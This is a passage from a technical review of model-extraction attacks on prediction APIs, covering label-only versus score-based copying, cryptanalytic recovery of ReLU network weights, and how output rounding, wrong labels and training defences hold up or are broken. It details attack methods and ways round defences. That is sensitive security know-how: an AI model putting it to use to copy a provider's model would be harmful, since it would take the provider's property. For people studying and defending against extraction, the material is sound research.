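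| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 60.5% | 72.3% | 11.8 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 64.5% | 76.0% | 11.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 200,000 | 46.0% | 58.5% | 12.5 |

Three of the rows used more queries for scores than for labels, which probably exaggerates those gaps, but only a little, because Sanyal and colleagues found that their label-only copies had stopped improving by 8 million queries. The figures for Shi and colleagues need more caution, because their copy reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10 with no queries, after training on generated pictures of the ten classes. Adding 5,000 labels raised that accuracy by only about a point, while the same number of scores raised it by eight.

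Labels are a worse substitute for scores when there are more classes. The gap between copies trained on labels and copies trained on scores is 2 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and about 12 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The number of possible boundaries between pairs of classes grows from 45 with 10 classes to 4,950 with 100. A label shows which side of the nearby boundaries an image is on, while a list of scores also shows how the target ranks the other classes for that image.

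The gap between copying from scores and copying from labels also widens when the extractor has no related pictures. In the two rows for Sanyal and colleagues, starting from photographs of unrelated objects instead of drawn shapes cut the gap from 6.7 points to 1.9. On CIFAR-100, label-only copies reached 72.83% when the extractor had CIFAR-10's photographs and 43.56% with drawn shapes. The review by Oliynyk and colleagues includes two larger gaps on CIFAR-10. An attack by Atli and colleagues with 100,000 unrelated images reached 88.2% with scores and 53.6% with labels. Another attack, which generated its own images, reached 84.7% using scores from 13 million queries and 29.6% using labels from 6 million.

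A likely reason is that labels lose the most information when the target is unsure. For the photograph with a cat score of 0.7054, a label amounts to reporting a score of 1, an error of 0.29, while rounding to two decimals causes an error of at most 0.005. With a cat score of 0.99, the label would be off by only 0.01. A target is usually almost certain about pictures like those it was trained on and much less certain about unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why Orekondy and colleagues found labels much worse than scores for bird species but almost as good for CIFAR10.

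An extractor can partly make up for missing scores by sending more queries, so withholding them hinders extraction most when the query budget is small. In one attack that Oliynyk and colleagues list, which used active learning on unrelated pictures, 10,000 queries gave 77.3% agreement with scores and 64.2% with labels. With labels, it took 30,000 queries to reach 78.4%, about three times as many. In other attacks, even far more queries did not close the gap. On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues got 87.9% from 200,000 labels and 88.8% from 5,000 scores. (One sentence of their paper gives 87% for 5,000 labels, but their tables and other results fit a lower figure.) On CIFAR-100, Rosenthal and colleagues' copies reached 69.5% after 2.4 million queries with scores, but only 64.5% after 10 million with labels.

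At the smallest query budgets, an extractor with no images fails whether or not it sees scores. Shi and colleagues gave five earlier generator attacks 5,000 queries each on CIFAR-10, and all ended between 10% and 14%, with or without scores. Even with 250,000 queries, the label-only copies made by Rosenthal and colleagues reached 26% on one CIFAR-10 target and 33% on another. Hiding scores gains the provider little in these cases, because the extractor's lack of images already protects the model.

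### When labels are all that is left

A provider that returns only labels has no scores left to round, truncate or withhold. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that the attack of Sanyal and colleagues got past the defences that don't try to detect the extractor. The provider can still return wrong labels, but honest customers receive them too. Oliynyk and colleagues tried two defences that changed about 1% of the target model's labels, and in most cases the copies lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy.

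Pei and colleagues prove a bound on how much wrong labels can slow an extractor down. Let q be the number of queries that an active learner needs when every label is correct, φ the highest chance that any one label is wrong, and δ the accepted chance of failure. If φ is below one half, the extractor can succeed, with a failure chance of at most 2δ, using

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\varphi)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

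queries. Raising φ from nearly zero to 10% multiplies the bound by about 1.6. To multiply it by 25, the provider would have to give wrong answers 40% of the time, and nobody would pay for that. The theorem treats the errors as random, however. A provider could always return the same wrong label for the same input, and then asking again would not help the extractor.

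## Exact weight recovery and the effect of rounding

An extractor who wants a neural network's exact weights, rather than a network that behaves like it, has to measure very small differences between outputs. Rounding removes those differences and stops the best-known attack completely. It is much less effective against an extractor who expects the rounding and compares inputs that are further apart. All the tests of how much rounding is needed to stop this kind of extractor used very small networks.

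### Why each kink reveals one unit

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted inputs and bias add up to a positive number, and otherwise off. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2+0.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$$

If x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ rises from −2, both units are off at first, so the output stays at 0. At x₁ = −1 the second unit turns on and the output starts to fall with a slope of −2. At x₁ = −0.25 the first unit turns on too, and the slope becomes 4. The graph is straight between these points. The output of a ReLU network of any size is also piecewise linear, and it bends only where a unit switches on or off.

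The extractor can recover the first unit's weights, up to a scale factor, from the kink at −0.25. The slope in the x₁ direction changes by 6 there, which is the unit's weight for x₁ (2) times the weight on its output (3). The second unit is on at both sides of the kink, so its contribution cancels. In the x₂ direction, the slope is −2 where the first unit is off and −5 where it is on, a change of −3. The two changes, (6, −3), are three times the true weights (2, −1). The unit's total must be zero at the kink, so on the same scale its bias is 1.5, which is three times 0.5. The extractor can't determine the factor of 3 and doesn't need to, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

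### The 2020 attack

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses this picture to attack networks with several layers. The attack needs the same access as the one in *Navigating the Deep*, including a known architecture and raw 64-bit outputs.

The extractor first looks for kinks along a random line through the input space. If the slopes at the two ends of a stretch differ, some unit switches in between, so the extractor halves the stretch and repeats the check. Once only one kink is left, the extractor can compute where the two straight pieces cross instead of halving further. In the example, the pieces are −2x₁ − 2 and 4x₁ − 0.5, which cross at x₁ = −0.25. One more query there checks that the output is −1.5, as it should be if there is no other kink nearby.

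At each kink, the extractor takes a tiny step to either side along every input and records how the slope changes. This measurement assumes that the kink comes from a first-layer unit, but in a deeper network some kinks come from later layers. The extractor keeps only the weight ratios that repeat, because two kinks of the same first-layer unit give the same ratios, while kinks from later layers give ratios that don't match any others.

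The extractor still has to find the signs. Weights of (6, −3) with a bias of 1.5 put the kink in the same place as (−6, 3) with a bias of −1.5, but the unit is on for opposite sides of it. To tell them apart, the extractor moves from the kink in a direction that changes this unit's total but no other unit's. Going from (−0.25, 0) to (−0.15, −0.1) raises the output by 0.9, while going the opposite way changes nothing, so the unit is on in the first direction. The extractor can't always change one unit alone, especially when a layer is wider than the input. When it can't, the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs, about a million for a layer of 20 units and about 10⁷⁷ for a layer of 256.

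Once the extractor knows the first layer, it can compute that layer's output for any input and attack the remaining layers as a smaller network. This is harder than the first round because about half of the known layer's units are off at any given kink. The weights attached to those units are hidden, so the extractor has to combine measurements from several kinks of each unit it is recovering. The last layer has no ReLU, so the extractor can find its weights by solving a set of linear equations.

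In the results table, each network's name lists its layer widths, starting with the inputs, and the error is an upper bound on the difference between the copy's output and the target's.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 334 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
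| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The largest extraction took under an hour. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of that size and produced a copy whose output could be off by as much as 34.

Later work removed several of the limits. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search through sign combinations with a method whose running time grows only polynomially. They recovered the signs of a CIFAR10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that the 30 minutes cover only the signs, because Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed without testing that recovering the weight values would be quick.

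An attacker doesn't always need to know the architecture in advance. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, worked out the kernel sizes, strides and pooling of small convolutional networks from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered weights. Extracting one such network took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes in total, and finding the architecture required no queries beyond those needed to recover the weights. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to smooth activation functions, which have no kinks, by measuring higher-order derivatives. This probably makes the attack more sensitive to rounding, because each further derivative is a difference between already small differences.

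### Which steps need the decimals

The 2020 attack takes tiny steps because a large one might cross another unit's kink and mix the two units' weights. But a tiny step changes the output only slightly, so the extractor has to read the change from the output's last digits.

Suppose the API rounds the example network's output to five decimals, and the extractor measures the slope at x₁ = 0, where the true slope is 4, using a step of 10⁻⁶. The true output changes by 4 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the rounding step of 10⁻⁵. Usually the two rounded outputs are identical and the measured slope is 0. Sometimes a rounding boundary lies between the true outputs, so the rounded outputs differ by 10⁻⁵ and the measured slope is 10.

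Errors also grow from layer to layer. Even with 64-bit outputs, Carlini and colleagues found that finite differences gave first-layer weights accurate only to about 10⁻⁶. By the second layer the error had grown to 10⁻⁴, which can be enough to make the third layer unrecoverable. They reduced the error by using the partly recovered network to predict where a unit's kinks should be, searching for the real kinks nearby, and solving for the weights again. This improved the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹, but it again depends on finding kinks very precisely.

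### A defence that stops the original attack

The fullest test of rounding against this attack is *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student report by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja for an MIT course in spring 2026. They used networks of at most about 3,300 parameters, kept the weights and computation in 64-bit precision, and rounded only the final output. Here, rounding to N bits means using a rounding step of 2^(1−N), so 16 bits is between four and five decimal places, and 8 bits is about two.

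The original code was run on three architectures, with three differently initialised networks of each. It succeeded in 8 of 9 runs at 64 bits and in none at 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. No precision between 64 and 32 bits was tested, so the original attack may well fail with much lighter rounding than 32 bits.

Noman and colleagues say the attack failed because it relies on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less, about 50 times smaller than the rounding step at 32 bits. The step sizes they list also suggest a second cause. With steps of 10⁻⁶, rounding at 32 bits can shift a measured slope change by almost 0.001. The 2020 attack treats two measurements as agreeing only if they are within 10⁻⁵ of each other, so it would no longer match measurements from the same unit.

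Rounding the weights did not work nearly as well as a defence. When Noman and colleagues rounded each weight to 16 bits and computed the output in full precision, the original attack still succeeded almost every time, and it failed only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, with kinks as sharp as before, so the attack recovers the rounded weights, which are the ones the provider is using.

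### Larger steps inside one piece

Since the network is exactly linear between kinks, a slope measured over a long distance is as good as one measured over a short distance, as long as no unit switches on the way. Noman and colleagues built an attack on this. The extractor picks a point x and a direction d, queries at distance R on both sides, and computes

$$\frac{f_r(x+Rd)-f_r(x-Rd)}{2R}$$

where f_r is the rounded output. Each answer is off by at most half the rounding step s, so the slope is off by at most

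$$\frac{s}{2R}$$

In the example with five decimals, R = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.00005 on a slope of 4, whereas a step of 10⁻⁶ gave an error of 4 or 6.

The attack starts with a small R and quadruples it until the two outputs are at least 64 rounding steps apart, which keeps the slope error below about 1.6%. Each time, it checks that the output at the midpoint is close to the average of the outputs at the two ends. If it isn't, there is a kink between the ends, and the attack halves R. If it can't reach 64 steps, it accepts as few as four. It measures slopes at many points along random lines and uses the differences between slopes at neighbouring points as candidates for a unit's weights. It then groups about 200 candidates by direction and takes the median of each group, which reduces the remaining error.

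The table shows how many runs succeeded, across all three architectures for the original attack and across the two main ones, 20-10-1 and 40-20-1, for the adapted attack. The two columns on the right give the relative output error for single runs on other networks, where 0.12 means the copy's outputs were off by 12% on average.

| Bits | Rounding step | Average change to the output | Original attack | Adapted attack | Error, 80-40-1 | Error, 10-15-15-1 |
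|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 0.12 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 6 of 6 | 0.11 | – |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 5 of 6 | 0.35 | – |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 | 0.68 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 0.74 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.125 | a few per cent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 | failed | failed |

On this evidence, Noman and colleagues put the threshold between 16 and 18 bits and advise providers to round to 16 bits or fewer. Rounding to 16 bits changes the output by about five parts in a million, which few customers would notice. At 32 bits the change is smaller still, but it is above the noise of 64-bit arithmetic (around 10⁻¹⁶), contrary to their report's claim.

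### Is 16 bits safe?

The threshold is less sharp than the report's summary suggests. One of the three 40-20-1 runs failed at 18 bits and one succeeded at 16. More importantly, the report's own deeper network, 10-15-15-1, was copied just as well at 8 bits as at 32. That was a single run on a network with about 420 parameters, so it doesn't prove much, but it contradicts the report's statement that neither attack succeeds at 8 bits.

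It is also unclear how much "success" means here, because Noman and colleagues counted a copy as useful if its relative output error was below 0.5. This threshold is lenient, since a copy that always returned zero would score 1, and the 2020 attack achieved errors of 10⁻⁷ or less. At 32 bits, the best copies of the two small architectures had errors of about 10⁻⁴, while the 80-40-1 copy had an error of 12% after 7.7 million queries.

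Low output error is also weak evidence that a copy has the target's weights. The attack's last step fits the output layer to the target's answers, which may hide mistakes in earlier layers. This could explain why the error of the 10-15-15-1 copies stayed nearly constant regardless of rounding. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a copy of a classifier can likewise agree with the target on a test set without having its weights.

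The failures at 16 bits don't show that rounding removed the information, either. Noman and colleagues attribute them to a conflict under coarse rounding, where R has to be long enough to cover many rounding steps but short enough to stay inside one linear piece. But the extractor can also search for the exact points where the rounded answer changes, as with logistic regression. If the example network's output is rounded to one decimal and x₂ stays at 0, the answer changes from 0.0 to 0.1 at x₁ = 0.1375 and from 0.1 to 0.2 at x₁ = 0.1625. The true output rises by exactly 0.1 over that distance of 0.025, so the slope is 4. Repeated halving finds each point in about 40 queries, which should give the slope to about ten digits if the target computes in 64-bit precision. The method needs only two such changes inside one linear piece, whereas the MIT attack aims for 64 steps. Noman and colleagues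 noted that these changes mark exact output values, but they counted rounding steps and didn't measure the distances between changes. Their threshold therefore applies only to one particular attack.

Larger networks are probably harder to extract. A line through the input space of a network with thousands of units will usually cross many more kinks than one through a network with 30, so each linear piece is shorter and the extractor has less room to work within it. Noman and colleagues expect the same kind of threshold in large networks, because they think it depends on the statistics of the weights rather than the number of parameters, but they tested nothing larger than 80-40-1.

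A provider could also make the rounding random, so that an output between two allowed values sometimes goes up and sometimes down. An extractor who can repeat a query can average out the randomness, so this mostly raises the number of queries needed. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with limits on queries, since their attack used between 7.7 and 47.8 million queries on the 80-40-1 network, which would be conspicuous from a single customer.

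Another defence, TraintoDefend, trains the units in a layer to have similar weights, so that attacks mistake one unit for another. Existing attacks failed against it when given 48 hours. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* traced the failure to the step that groups measurements by unit, and changed only that step. Recovery of the protected layer's weights, up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks tested.

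### Low precision inside the model

Rounding the output is different from running the whole model in low precision, which many providers do to save memory and time. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, tested the effect of low precision on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 units. They simulated 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and tried to recover one unit at a time. Unlike the 2020 method, theirs uses all of the network's outputs at once. Every output shows the same unit switching, so combining them averages out some of the error without extra queries.

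The table gives the median of the largest error in any of a unit's weights or its bias, after scaling the weight vector to length 1. Where there are two figures, the first is for networks with random weights and the second is for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Arithmetic | Kinks that gave a usable measurement | Error, 2020 method | Error, all outputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 100% / 99% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
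| 32-bit | 98% / 97% | 0.0075 / 0.0041 | 0.0028 / 0.0008 |
| 16-bit | 2.4% / 1.1% | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

With 32-bit arithmetic, the attack still recovers each unit approximately, but errors of that size would grow in deeper layers. With 16-bit arithmetic, it almost completely fails, even on a network with one hidden layer.

Abad and colleagues derive the same kind of error bound as the MIT report. Their large-step version cut the error to around 10⁻¹⁵ at 64 bits, but at 32 bits its error was more than ten times that of their version with short, fixed steps. This is because low-precision arithmetic adds small errors throughout the computation, which hide the kinks that the extractor is trying not to cross. None of the 14,400 intervals that the 64-bit attack accepted crossed a kink, but about half of those accepted at 32 bits did. Rounding only the final output of a 64-bit model leaves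 the kinks much easier to detect, which helps explain why the MIT students' large steps worked.

Many large models run in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives them some protection from these attacks even before their provider rounds the outputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the existing attacks don't apply to its convolutional networks, which use 16-bit computation and are larger than the usual targets. Language models are even harder to attack this way because the attacks need to change inputs by tiny amounts, and a customer who sends text can only change whole tokens.

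Carlini and colleagues wrote that adding noise or returning only the label would easily break their attack. Returning only the label does break it, but researchers have since found other ways to recover the weights of small networks from labels alone.

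## Exact weight recovery from labels alone

An API that returns only the top class hides the kinks in a network's output, but an extractor can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network this boundary consists of flat pieces, and most of the bends between them occur where a unit inside the network switches on or off. An extractor who locates enough of a unit's bends can calculate its weights. Rounding the scores has no effect on this attack, because the attack uses only the label.

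### Reading weights from a bend

Take the two-unit network from the previous section:

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2+0.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$$

Suppose its owner uses it to sort inputs into three classes: "high" if f is above −1, "medium" if it is between −3 and −1, and "low" if it is below −3. The API returns only the class.

The extractor picks one input labelled "high" and one labelled "medium", and halves the gap between them until it reaches a point on the boundary, such as (0, 0.1). It then raises x₁ by 0.1 and searches for the x₂ that leads back to the boundary. It finds x₂ = 0.18, so the boundary has a slope of 0.8 there. The extractor follows this line to the left, checking as it goes that the label still changes across it. The check fails beyond (−1/3, −1/6), where the boundary bends because the first unit has switched off, and a new measurement gives a slope of −1.

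One bend gives only one point where the first unit's total is zero. The boundary between "medium" and "low" bends for the same reason at (0, 0.5), which gives a second point. The line through both points is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, and its coefficients are the unit's true weights and bias, up to a common factor. As with scores, the size of the factor doesn't matter, but the extractor still has to find its sign, which determines the side of the line where the unit is on.

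The second unit is on everywhere along both boundaries, so the point where it switches can't be found from either one. A copy that treats it as always on would still give the same label as the target for every input. As with linear models, labels also don't determine the scale of the logits, so "exact" recovery from labels reproduces the target's decisions but not its confidence scores.

A classifier of small pictures may have 784 inputs instead of two. Each bend is then a flat edge with 782 dimensions, and two different edges of the same first-layer unit are enough to determine its weights. The extractor has to measure the boundary's tilt on both sides of each edge, which takes a separate search for each of the 784 inputs. After recovering the first layer, the extractor can repeat the process on the next.

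### The attacks of 2024

Yi Chen and colleagues noted in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) that earlier work had treated label-only access as a defence against exact recovery. They then recovered weights from labels, but only for two-class networks, the largest of which had four units in two hidden layers. Their method tried every combination of signs, so its running time grew exponentially.

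A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) replaced trying every combination with moving along the boundary. The extractor starts at a bend, moves in the direction that raises the unit's total, and measures how far it gets before a unit in a later layer switches. It then does the same in the opposite direction. When the unit is on, its changes reach the later layers, so a later unit tends to switch sooner. Because this doesn't always happen, the extractor takes a vote over about 100 bends for each unit in the first layer and about 1,000 for each unit in deeper layers.

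The paper reports extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units, but an outsider could not have repeated this because the program read the tilt of the boundary and the states of the units directly from the model's internals. The running time also left out the step that sorts the bends by unit, which compares them in pairs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that this comparison would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for 100,000 bends in the network's first layer.

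### Is the cost really polynomial?

Carlini and colleagues claimed that the work of extraction grows polynomially, meaning like a fixed power of the network's size and depth. This depends on the extractor finding bends for every unit with a manageable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this on trained networks and found units that almost never switch. For some of them, the number of queries needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth, which means it can multiply with every extra layer.

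The extractor can ignore a unit that is always off, because it adds nothing to the output. A unit that is always on affects every later layer but never bends the decision boundary, so the extractor can't find its weights in the usual way. Missing even one such unit makes the measurements for the next layer wrong, which can stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues knew about these units but considered them rare.

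Ito and colleagues also found a way to work around units that are always on. Such a unit is a linear function, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and an attacker can recover the combination from the bends of next-layer units. The resulting copy has different weights from the target but gives the same answers as long as the unit stays on. The copy of the two-unit network that kept its second unit always on works in the same way.

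Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that does use only labels, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. They built this network instead of training it, so the demonstration doesn't answer the objection. They chose orthogonal weights and set the biases so that each unit is on for about half of the inputs, which rules out always-on units and makes the signs much easier to find. *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents a polynomial-time method for finding signs, but finding the bends is a separate step. The polynomial claim therefore seems right for networks whose units all switch reasonably often, but a deep trained network isn't guaranteed to be one of them.

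### Complete extraction of trained networks

Sorting the bends was the first bottleneck researchers removed in 2026. The 2024 method tests whether two bends lie on the same flat surface by comparing about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. Chen and colleagues need only four vectors, which describe the boundary's tilt on either side of each bend. Some combination of the two tilts at a bend gives the direction of the unit's weights, so if both bends belong to the same unit, the four vectors span at most three dimensions instead of four.

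Their faster method roughly estimates the unit's weights from each bend alone, then compares the estimates. It sorted 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the 2024 method. Using only labels, they then recovered, up to sign, the weights of the first two layers of a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. The first layer took 21 million queries and three minutes, and the second took 1.8 billion queries and just over four hours. They stopped in the third layer after 26 of the 64 units, which had taken 4.9 billion queries and over six hours. The recovered weights were accurate to about 10⁻¹¹.

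Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found a more efficient way to determine the signs. A unit's weights contribute to the tilt of the boundary only when the unit is on. In the two-unit network, the vector perpendicular to the boundary is (−2, −2) where the first unit is off and (4, −5) where it is on. The difference, (6, −3), is three times the unit's weights.

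The extractor can learn only the direction of each vector from labels, not its length, so it can't subtract one from the other. It can calculate the cosine between each vector and the unit's weights, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for parallel ones. The cosine is −0.32 on the off side and 0.91 on the on side. A single bend can mislead because other units may happen to point the same way. Ito and colleagues therefore combine about 50 bends per unit and correct for directions that many units share. This takes no extra queries, since the extractor already has the bends.

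They tested the method on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, starting from error-free measurements. It got 506 of 510 signs right, while the boundary walk got 337 right from the same bends. A further check corrected the remaining four.

With this step solved, they extracted whole trained networks from labels alone. The networks classified digits or pictures of clothing and had 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 units. Deep layers of trained networks are harder to extract because their units switch in only a few patterns. As a result, bends from a later layer, and parts of the decision boundary itself, can look as if they belong to the layer under attack. To rule out bends from later layers, the extractor predicts where else a candidate unit should bend the boundary and checks whether it does. Some weights also stay hidden because the unit that feeds them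 is off whenever the target unit switches. In those cases, Ito and colleagues search for more informative bends or work from the next layer, as they did for always-on units.

They recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. With each unit's weight vector scaled to length 1, the largest distance between a recovered vector and the true one was 9 × 10⁻⁶. The copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so the figures don't directly measure how well the copies handle pictures. None of the four networks had an always-on unit, so these results don't show how often such units occur in wider or deeper networks.

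Copying a network of about 14,000 parameters took 5.3 billion queries when it had four layers and 106 billion when it had six. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, and the extractor collected 20,000 bends for each four-layer network and 400,000 for each six-layer one. At the 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, the bills would be $2.7 million and $53 million. A customer sending 1,000 queries a second would need two months for the smaller networks and more than three years for the larger ones. Ito and colleagues chose how many bends to collect, so the twentyfold rise from four layers to six doesn't measure how the minimum number of queries grows.

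Exact weight recovery from labels can fail on wider networks even when the attacker has extra help. Biswas and colleagues let their program read the target's gradients, internal values and parameters, then used labels to complete a copy from the weights it had recovered. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies agreed with the target on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

### Unknown architectures

Ito and colleagues assume that the extractor knows how many layers and units the target has. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement for fully connected networks, but its attack needs raw outputs. To find the number of units in a layer, the extractor runs part of the attack with each guess, starting from one. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end with one zero for each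 surplus unit.

A faster version uses the test for signs. For each unit, the extractor builds two inputs that should change only that unit's total, one raising it and the other lowering it. The input that keeps the unit off leaves the output unchanged only if the extractor has found every unit in the layer, because any it has missed will change too. On a network with layers of 40, 20, 10, 10 and 1, this attack took about 281,000 queries and 19 seconds, compared with 301,000 queries and 17 seconds for an attack that knew the architecture. Keeping the architecture secret gave this network almost no extra protection.

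The same is true of small convolutional networks when the API returns only labels. Liu and colleagues' method for reading kernel sizes and pooling from the recovered weights works whether those weights come from kinks or from bends, because both give the same vectors. They recovered the architecture of their two standard test networks exactly from either kind of answer. The extractor needs to know only the number of inputs and outputs, but it must be able to send any input, and the target must use ReLU units and 64-bit arithmetic.

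### What withholding scores costs the extractor

Chen and colleagues were the first to extract convolutional networks with max pooling using only labels. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, so bends from different units give information about the same weights. This saves many queries. Their results include LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, for which they also quote figures from an earlier attack that used raw outputs. The table compares label-only attacks with attacks on raw outputs. The figures for convolutional networks cover the convolutional layers, and the parameter counts are approximate.

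| Target | Parameters | API returns | Queries | Computing time | Largest weight error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-kernel convolutional network | 50 | Labels | 340 million | 1.5 hours | 2 × 10⁻¹² | Chen and colleagues |
| Two-kernel convolutional network | 50 | Raw outputs | 1.5 million | under 3 minutes | – | Liu and colleagues |
| LeNet-5 | 2,600 | Labels | 2.1 billion | 13 hours | 10⁻¹¹ | Chen and colleagues |
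| LeNet-5 | 2,600 | Raw outputs | 160 million | 42 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | Chen and colleagues |
| Four hidden layers of 16 | 13,500 | Labels | 5.3 billion | 2 to 5 minutes after finding the bends | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Ito and colleagues |
| Six hidden layers of 16 | 14,100 | Labels | 106 billion | about an hour after finding the bends, plus time for signs | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Ito and colleagues |
| Two hidden layers of 64 | 55,000 | Raw outputs, architecture unknown | 8.4 million | 44 minutes | – | Shen and colleagues |

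Withholding scores multiplied the number of queries by 13 for LeNet-5 and by more than 200 for the two-kernel network. The fully connected networks are harder to compare because the targets differ, but Ito and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries for their four-layer networks as Shen and colleagues needed for a network with four times as many parameters. The label-only attack on LeNet-5 took less computing time than the one on raw outputs, probably because it sorted its measurements more efficiently, so hiding scores mainly increases the number of queries. This helps providers, who can count and limit queries but can't control how much computing an extractor does.

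### A defence aimed at sorting

TraintoDefend, the defence from the previous section, adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the weights of chosen pairs of units. Its designers, Kurian and Aysu, hoped that similar units would switch together, so that each measurement would mix the weights of both.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* shows that similar units often switch at different inputs, so the extractor can still measure them separately. The older attack failed because it assigned two measurements to the same unit if enough of their weight ratios matched, which merged units that were similar in only some weights. The paper's rule fits a single scale to all the weights at once and checks that the biases also agree on that scale.

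These experiments used raw outputs. A label-only attack also has to sort its measurements by unit, and the rough estimates that Chen and colleagues compare might make similar units easier to confuse. The defence could therefore be somewhat more useful behind a label-only API, but a provider shouldn't rely on that.

### Why a language model is still out of reach

Like the attacks that use scores, the label-only attacks need to change inputs by tiny amounts. A language model's customer can't do this, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". Ordinary image services also restrict the extractor, though less severely, because a standard image file allows only 256 brightness levels for each colour of a pixel.

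The network's architecture is another obstacle. These attacks rely on flat pieces of boundary that join at sharp bends, which ReLU layers produce. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, multiplies values computed from the input by one another and passes some of the products through softmax. Normalization rescales a vector by a measure of its own size. Both make the output curve smoothly, so a straight line soon leaves the boundary even when no unit has switched. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Asselineau and colleagues developed an attack for such functions, but it needs raw outputs.

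The number of parameters is another obstacle. Ito and colleagues used about 390,000 queries per parameter on their four-layer networks and 7.5 million on their six-layer ones. Even the small Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million parameters. At the lower of these rates, extracting it would take over 200 trillion queries, or more than 7,000 years at 1,000 queries a second. The true figure could be far from this, because the number of queries per parameter depends on the network's width and depth, but faster sorting would not reduce it enough to make extraction practical. Many large models also run in low-precision arithmetic, which would make the measurements harder.

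The 2026 attacks described here removed the need to know the architecture and extended label-only extraction to max pooling. None of them handles token inputs, attention or normalization. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, from November 2026, describes how Coqueret and colleagues get around part of the problem by measuring a device's electromagnetic signals to see which units are on. This requires physical access to the hardware, which an API customer doesn't have.

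## Top-k truncation of language model log-probabilities

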